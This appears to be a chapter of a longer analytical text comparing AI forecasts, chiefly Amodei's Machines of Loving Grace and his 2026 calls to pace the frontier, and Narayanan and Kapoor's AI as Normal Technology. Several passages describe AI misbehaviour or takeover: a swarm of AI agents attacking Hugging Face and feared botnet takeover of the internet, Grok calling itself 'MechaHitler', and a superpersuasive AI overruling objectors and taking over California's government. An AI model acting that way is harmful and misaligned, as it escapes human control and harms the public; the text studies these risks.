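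## Machines of Loving Grace, a forecast of abundance

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed forecast in which AI cures most diseases and people survive to benefit. In the race ending of AI 2027, by contrast, AI cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" appears if everything goes right. He thought it might appear as early as 2026, though possibly much later, and he doesn't discuss how to build it. He worked in biology and neuroscience before turning to AI, and most of his numbers, which he calls guesses, concern medicine.

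### A country of geniuses, and what would slow it down

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone for weeks on one task. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

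Amodei rejects two views of how quickly such a country would change the world. The first is that superior intelligence would solve nearly every scientific and practical problem within days. He thinks this ignores how long it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He says Yglesias and the economist Tyler Cowen have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He finds it just as implausible as the first, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress.

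Amodei finds a middle position using the economic concept of marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. If an air force has 100 planes and 50 pilots, another pilot puts another plane in the air, but once it has 100 pilots, one more adds almost nothing. Amodei wants forecasters to consider the marginal returns to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

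He lists five factors that could hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones finish.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.
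- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for bad reasons. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum of energy for every bit it erases.

Sixteen years earlier, Kelly had argued against thinkism by citing the slow pace of cell processes and the lack of data from particle colliders. Amodei accepts both points but expects some of these limits to loosen with time.

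Testing an anti-ageing drug by seeing how long people live, for example, takes decades, however clever the researchers are. But clever researchers might find a biomarker, a measurement that shows how far a body has aged. If the biomarker responded within a year, they could test a drug and replace it with a better one several times in a decade. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers of ageing are the most important thing missing from the search for longer life.

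The original limit remains, though. A drug might improve the biomarker without extending anyone's life, and the only way to find out is to see how long patients live. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that people could double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it.

His essay therefore rests on the weak premise. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other factors over time, which moves him partway towards the strong premise, but he thinks most of them will never fully disappear, and he treats physical laws as absolute. The timeline then depends on how fast the limits loosen and in what order, which he calls the key question. Kapoor and colleagues class him with people who take bottlenecks lightly, but a fairer criticism would be that he recognises the bottlenecks but underestimates them.

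### The compressed 21st century

Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, about one a year. These are often tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

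Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent is the limit. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries came from small projects that nobody expected much of, so a lack of money probably wasn't what delayed them. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. They also often come later than they could have. Amodei notes that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

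That last example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. The gene editor followed about five years later. A cleverer biologist might have run the experiment sooner, but it would still have been necessary.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up also assumes that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries brought only half of all progress and started to come ten times as often, while the other half continued at its usual pace, biology as a whole would go 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress rather than 100. The assumption is plausible for laboratory work but less so for studies that follow patients for decades.

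Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of biology into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Both mean progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more, but the longer period leaves time for experiments that must be done in sequence. If a treatment needs *n* rounds of experiments and each round takes *L* years, nobody can finish it in less than *n* × *L* years. Even a country of geniuses would need five years for a treatment with five one-year rounds, but it could develop a thousand such treatments in parallel. Kokotajlo and Lifland fit 118 years of AI research into about one. Amodei doubts that much progress in a single year is possible in biology, where experiments run on cells rather than chips.

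The compressed century would bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious disease, an end to most cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei also expects clinical trials to go faster, mainly because drugs that work very well are easier to test. He supports these forecasts partly by extending past trends, which fall slightly short of his forecasts. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in a century, but he thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he describes another doubling as "on trend". But he admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often of children, whereas the next one would require slowing ageing.

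### Poverty and growth

Amodei is less confident about economics, because human constraints and intrinsic complexity matter more there. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for growth is 20% a year across the developing world. Ten percentage points would come from AI-assisted economic policy, matching the growth several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century, and the other ten from the spread of new technology.

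Amodei says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, Africa's income of about $2,000 per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's was around $13,000 in 2024, so Africa would need at least the full decade, even if its population didn't grow. The 20% figure also probably counts some growth twice. It adds ten points for new technology to the 10% that East Asian countries achieved partly by adopting foreign technology.

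People can limit what AI achieves at every step of this forecast. Governments have to want the AI's advice, and Amodei does not think they should hand economic policy to an AI. Corrupt officials can divert the money, and patients can refuse the medicine. He gives no growth rate for rich countries, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. A pragmatist could agree with much of this.

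### Andreessen's universal problem solver

Andreessen comes much closer to the strong premise. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and believes that more technology can solve any material problem. His two cornerstone resources, intelligence and energy, fit the weak premise on their own, but he also says people should "drive them both to infinity". He expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils once both are too cheap to meter. He does not discuss how long cells take to grow or how many experiments must wait for earlier ones.

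The obstacles he does discuss are political, and he lists them as enemies: bureaucracy, central planning, and the Precautionary Principle. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and so concedes that AI, however intelligent, still needs permission.

Andreessen and Amodei use the example of nuclear power differently. Andreessen recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and insists that America could still build them whenever it decides to. Amodei cites nuclear power as a technology that works but has had much less effect than it could have. Engineers had solved the main technical problem half a century ago, yet the plants still do not exist. Andreessen is campaigning, so he can treat this as a grievance, but Amodei is forecasting and has to allow for the same thing happening with AI. Andreessen can avoid that question because his manifesto gives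 no date for its "intelligence takeoff".

### One picture of AI, two outcomes

Amodei's forecast has the same three links as the timeline that Williams describes, but he claims less at each one.

| Link | Standard timeline | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Speeds up AI progress dramatically | Will probably happen, with less effect than people imagine |
| Superintelligence | Far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Beyond a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, in millions of fast copies |
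| Transformation | Very soon after superintelligence | Five to ten years for medicine, less certain for poverty, no firm prediction for politics |

Amodei's medical forecast could come true even if AI stopped improving at the level of a Nobel Prize winner, while the AI 2027 scenario depends on systems far more capable than that.

Hopeful and fearful forecasts can assume similar AI capabilities. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI. AI 2027 describes a similar workforce of fast artificial researchers. The forecasts differ on whether the AI's goals are safe and who controls it.

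*Machines of Loving Grace* deals with the AI's goals in a parenthesis. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The assumption that the AI is aligned affects the pace as well as the outcome, because an unaligned AI could ignore the constraints from humans on his list and would be limited only by the other four factors.

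Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, "scaling quickly", and keeping key resources from adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority and an offer to share the benefits to persuade other countries to stop competing. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is a warning about this plan, since a few people in the leading country could end up with the power. The plan also gave Amodei a reason to hurry, but two years later he was asking for AI development to slow down.

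### The call to slow down

The change came in stages. In June 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, the company said that Claude was writing 80% of its code and that an explosion in AI capabilities could be close. One of its founders wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

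*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but Amodei's forecast of the benefits had not changed. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which means 2031 to 2036. In October 2024 he had placed these cures 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline, which gives the same dates.

His view of automated AI research had changed. In 2024 he had put it in a footnote, expecting diminishing returns to limit its effect. By September 2026 he believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds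 of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei expects AI to advance quickly, which would leave little time for safety work and makes any time gained by a delay more valuable. But anyone who expects cures within a decade must also expect a delay to lead to more deaths. Amodei knows this well, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Andreessen considers the harm a delay would do but not the safety work it would allow.

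The September plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

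Anthropic began by setting itself a modest limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

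The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Amodei to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he should stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six voluntary waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei said he needed. The law might therefore provide enough time by Amodei's standard, but the voluntary wait would not. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits.

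Other critics look at who benefits from a slowdown. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slower one. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls to slow down may be sincere, but argues that slowing would also help the leading labs' business by giving them time to reduce what he calls overhangs, the gaps that open up as models advance. These motives are a good reason to want outside enforcement, but they do not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

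Some people who want AI to advance quickly expect less from it than Amodei does. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that opponents of an open letter in favour of pacing imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast". This fits Yglesias's claim that many opponents of the doomers are sceptical of superintelligence.

But an accelerationist can also favour slowing down. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The line adapts a military saying which means that people who rush make mistakes and lose more time than they saved. Rao first published the essay in his newsletter, Contraptions, on the weekend of Amodei's September call.

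Whether this holds for AI depends on how governments would respond to an accident. If a swarm of AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, frightened governments might restrict AI for decades, as some did with nuclear power. An accelerationist who thinks that likely should be willing to accept a delay of six weeks, or even a year, to prevent it. One who expects accidents to stay small, or voters to ignore them, would gain little from the delay.

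## AI as Normal Technology, the pragmatist forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, about two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They begin with the people and organisations that would have to use AI, whereas AI 2027 and *Machines of Loving Grace* begin with an extremely capable AI and work out how fast it could change the world.

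Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They recommend some of the slowness they forecast, so a reader who wants only the prediction has to separate it from the prescription. For example, they write that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. They describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities and leave out military AI.

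### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. The examples below come from slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
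| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Products are less reliable than demonstrations |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Software tailored to each person | Reorganisation and law-making take years |

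"Diffusion" here means only the last stage, although most people in this debate use the word for adoption as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on test scores because of the gap between invention and innovation. GPT-4 reportedly reached the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. On adoption, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

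Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors do the most harm. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex model will be used. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After failures like that, regulators and buyers want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect.

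These delays also slow invention. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's 2025 guide to the essay, contrasts the program AlphaZero with driverless cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but they have to practise on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone, and the process has taken two decades. Thinking faster between rounds of practice does not shorten the rounds, as with Amodei's sequential experiments.

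The forecast of decades depends mostly on this feedback loop, which is also the easiest part to dispute. Programmers can check code on a computer in seconds. *Lab vs. Life* notes that an AI trained to superhuman skill at such tasks might pick up general abilities that let it learn other jobs with little feedback.

### Forty years from power station to factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David used the same comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet made American business noticeably more productive.

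Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations within about three years. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Steam supplied around 80% (Devine, 1983). Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% of factory power in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

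The obstacle was the design of the factory. According to the History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts. Owners arranged the machines around it on several floors, based on how close each had to be to the engine. When electricity arrived, owners typically replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, so productivity barely improved.

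The gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own small motor. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, describes how this let architects do without heavy overhead shafts and design light, single-storey buildings, and let managers arrange the machines in the order the work required. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations opened. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace this rise to the new kind of factory, along with changes in management and the labour market.

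David pointed out that in 1990 the microprocessor was about as old as the light bulb had been in 1900. His comparison held up fairly well, since American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. But that was only about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared, a considerably shorter delay than electricity's. If the same delays applied to AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gains would arrive between 2047 and the early 2060s. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they don't support treating forty years as a fixed interval.

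Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI can diffuse slowly even though a company can send new software to hundreds of millions of people overnight, because having access to a model is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They grant that instant access removes one delay, which probably speeds up diffusion slightly. They think it also explains why AI's spread feels so fast. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a home computer, whereas now they must decide about each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it.

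The history of electricity supports their reply. Even in 1900, installing an electric motor was the easy part, and factory owners who did only that gained almost nothing.

A better objection is that AI can help install itself. An AI could study how a firm works, write the missing software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt to existing jobs instead of forcing employers to restructure jobs around it, as earlier technologies did.

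This would shorten part of the delay. In 1900 few engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory, and an AI could supply that knowledge cheaply. But David noted that owners also delayed because their old buildings still worked and replacing them would have been unprofitable, and better advice would not have changed that. The industries that electrified early tended to be growing and putting up new plants anyway. By analogy, AI should spread fastest where new firms can start from nothing and take customers from old ones. A software start-up might reorganise itself around AI in months. Hospitals and courts have no such competitors, and American air traffic control, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

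### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture places animals, people and machines on a single scale, with superintelligence far beyond the cleverest human. They object that intelligence has no clear definition that works across species, so nobody can measure it on one scale.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors did, with almost the same genes, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is another tool, and it is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with its help.

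Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, and the rest of the team answered them in July 2025. Their reply, published by the AI Futures Project, borrows from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a mostly joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, since a snake can be forty feet long and six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

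The joke works against the objection about definitions, because a vague scale can still have clear cases at its ends. It doesn't weaken the argument about power, because a machine can exceed a person in size and still be under that person's control, as a jumbo jet is under its pilot's.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more testable claim, that people already perform near the limit of what is possible at many tasks. Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks do. Medical research, for instance, is limited more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of calculation. In other areas, outcomes are partly random, so some error is unavoidable. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against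 their own interests.

Alexander and his colleagues accept that some forecasting error is unavoidable but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 1980, would have taken professional pundits as the limit. Researchers have since identified "superforecasters" who do much better than pundits, and have developed ways of combining many forecasts that do better still.

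Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought biology set the limit on human forecasting. They expect human forecasters to improve with better data and training, perhaps with AI's help. They argue that forecasting takes rather little computation, so a machine's speed gives it no decisive advantage.

This makes the prediction clearer but harder to refute. AI that only matched the best human teams would not refute it, and people can learn whatever AI discovers about forecasting. If the human team can also consult the AI, it need never do worse than the AI alone. A fairer test is whether people still improve the AI's forecasts. In chess, a human partner used to make a computer noticeably stronger but now adds almost nothing.

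### The clarifications of September 2025

Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the essay's new supporters had misunderstood it. In their guide, they explain that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

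They restate their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms occur when people deploy AI. This gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to shape the result. They call this a "very weak claim", one that many readers find almost tautological.

The claim as stated is modest, since hardly anyone denies that a technology needs users before it has effects. AI 2027 also includes a chain from technology to users to effects, though a short one with OpenBrain itself as the main user. The forecast of decades further requires that each link be slow and that better AI be unable to speed it up much, which is far from tautological.

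The guide also covers recursive self-improvement, which the essay had barely discussed because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to lead to superintelligence. At the time they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Since then Amodei has come to believe that AI is drastically speeding up work on its successors, which makes the footnote more important than it was in 2025.

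Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. When the AI 2027 team asks what 2027 will be like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They have some reason to be cautious, since Kokotajlo has conceded that his 2021 forecast of the following five years was largely wrong about society, even though they call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". But a forecast without intermediate dates is hard to check, and "decades" could mean anything from twenty years to ninety.

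### Common ground with the AI 2027 team

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 to write the joint statement that Asterisk published later that year. It sets out eleven points of agreement. On eight of them the authors also note a difference that remains:

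| Both sides agree that | They still differ over |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier, as the AI 2027 team suspects |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it without long feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much a benchmark score reveals about real work |
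| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or need much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls will still work on superhuman AI |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether people might hand over important decisions later |
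| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would cause an explosion at all |

The other three points are about policy. Both sides want AI companies to be more open and to accept independent audits. They also want governments to have more technical expertise, and they think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Some of the forecasts that both camps shared soon proved too cautious about AI capabilities. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI would not work by itself for long periods. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues were describing "mounting evidence" that teams of AI agents could do so on certain tasks, in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were making mathematical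 breakthroughs on their own by the summer of 2026. These errors weaken the case for treating the camps' agreement as a safe minimum.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

That is a bolder claim than their argument about diffusion requires, because people can keep a job without being better at it than AI. Radiology is an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan writes in his slides that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any known skill. If AI surpassed people in nearly every job by 2040 but employers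 were slow to use it, the argument about diffusion would still hold, but the 50-year forecast would have failed. However, the forecast covers only "many jobs", so it could come true even if AI were better at most jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They think companies will keep humans in charge mainly because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Lifland debated Kapoor on this in May 2025. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate, Lifland sees human supervision as a brief transition that will end when AI can supervise AI better than people can. His view follows if AI keeps getting more reliable, because companies will have less reason to pay people to look for errors.

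### Who sets the pace of adoption?

Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong users. They argue that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it questions after it returned.

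They also argue that AI bypasses institutions because it is easy to use. No doctor could have installed a sepsis predictor alone, but anyone can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. Alexander's team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures cover different uses, and neither measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

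Aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption only where they can succeed without the cautious ones. A law firm that adopts AI quickly can take clients from slower firms, but a drug company that does the same still has to wait for the regulator. AI 2027 avoids this limit by relying on only three groups of users: the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models, and Narayanan and Kapoor left the armed forces out of their essay. The two forecasts therefore largely describe different parts of society, and each could be right about the part it examines.

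The AI 2027 team also disputes the feedback loop. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning to drive does not have to take two decades. Machines take longer because they learn less from each example, and future AI may learn more. This is a good argument about learning, but developers also have to show that driverless cars are safe. A teenager gets a licence after a short test partly because insurers and governments have long experience of teenage drivers. A new kind of driver has no such record, so however fast it learns, someone has to observe it long enough to count rare accidents.

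Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to criminals, who are aggressive users too. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change. Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on defenders' ability to keep up with attackers. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who considers their original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI and accepts its account of the labour market, but finds its view of the dangers too relaxed. Thompson's views are consistent, because AI could raise productivity slowly and still make cyberattacks much worse next year.

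### The charge of "intelligence denialism"

Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, thinks most sincere disagreements about AI come from different views of what AI will be able to do. He sorts people by how many "pills" they have taken, where taking a pill is internet slang for accepting a hard truth. The first pill is that AI can do what it already does, the second is that it will soon do far more, and the third is that within our lifetimes it will do almost everything better than people. He considers it reasonable, though mistaken, to stop after two.

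He thinks people usually stop there because of "intelligence denialism", the idea that minds reach a ceiling and that being smarter than a smart human brings little benefit. He replies that an AI combining every human skill with all human knowledge, and working in parallel at much greater speed, would outclass everyone even if it were no cleverer than the best person in any one field. He also notices that people often show that superintelligence would not be all-powerful and then conclude that it would be more or less a normal technology. They mistakenly assume that refuting the strong intelligence premise also refutes the weak one.

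The charge applies to part of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion, and they have offered rather little evidence for this. But the charge doesn't apply to their argument about factories, which would hold even if intelligence had no ceiling. A brilliant engineer in 1900 could have designed the factory of 1925 and still have found no owner willing to tear down a working factory to build it.

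A reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested a more defensible version of the sceptical view. Intelligence might be like roundness, which can increase forever while each increase matters less. Practical calculations, for example, need only the first few of pi's infinitely many digits. This version replaces the question of whether intelligence has a limit with Amodei's question about its marginal returns, and the answer probably differs by task. More intelligence has plainly continued to improve results in mathematics, but it may soon stop improving predictions of close elections.

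### Could a persuasive AI build California's railway?

The pragmatist argument treats human institutions as the bottleneck, so it would fail if AI became extremely persuasive and could convince those institutions to remove the barriers. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI companies with superintelligence to overcome bottlenecks by, for instance, "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape".

An exchange quoted by Mowshowitz illustrates this. The AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion, in under ten years, with existing construction technology. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, answered no. The researcher Nat McAleese warned that anyone who found the answer obvious was overconfident. Ball conceded that nothing was certain, but he thought it unrealistic that AI would reform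 the state's environmental review law, CEQA, and then get tens of billions of dollars cleanly through California's government. He also thought other projects deserved priority.

California's railway is a well-chosen example because engineering is not the obstacle. In 2011 China opened a line from Beijing to Shanghai, much longer than California's would be, after about three years of construction and for well under $50 billion. When Californians approved a bond for their railway in 2008, officials expected it to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. By 2024 the estimate was around $100 billion, and no trains were running. The main difference is the number of parties that can delay the Californian line, including landowners, neighbours, towns, utilities and state agencies, many of which can go to court.

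If the project needs fifty separate consents and the AI has an independent 95% chance of winning each one, it wins all fifty only about 8% of the time. At 99%, it wins them all about 60% of the time. A real persuader could improve these odds by trying again or paying people to agree, but even an AI much more persuasive than any human might not win every consent. The opponents would have AI as well, and some of them would be right that the railway harms them.

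A clever persuader would therefore spend less effort on the fifty parties and more on changing the rules that let them object. Changing an ordinary state law takes a majority in both houses of the legislature and the governor's signature, which comes to 63 people. California made a change of this kind in June 2025, when it exempted much new housing in cities from environmental review after years of voter anger over housing costs. That took a great deal of public pressure but no superhuman persuasion. An AI could speed up such reforms by helping to organise public pressure and drafting good compromises. It would not need to exceed the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, since they apply it only to persuading people against their own interests, and many Californians would benefit from a fast train.

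Mowshowitz answers yes to Ecoffet, but says the AI would end up "incidentally taking over at least the California government". He cites instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as power. If an AI could win over every official, judge and landowner in the way of a railway, it could also win them over for any other goal.

If he is right, AI can remove the pragmatists' bottleneck, but the way it does so should worry accelerationists more than it worries pragmatists. The need for consent slows the railway because people can refuse. An AI that can always get round a refusal, by force or charm, has taken that power away. Anyone who hopes for rapid abundance this way has to assume that the AI would overrule everyone who objects to the railway but still obey when someone objects to the AI.

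## Where the predictions differ and by how much

The same formula can produce a forecast of a world transformed within months or of one that barely speeds up. It combines intelligence with the other inputs to progress, such as experiments, factories and permission. Forecasters disagree about how well extra intelligence makes up for a shortage of the other inputs, and about whether it can also increase their supply.

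### From Amdahl's law to a production function

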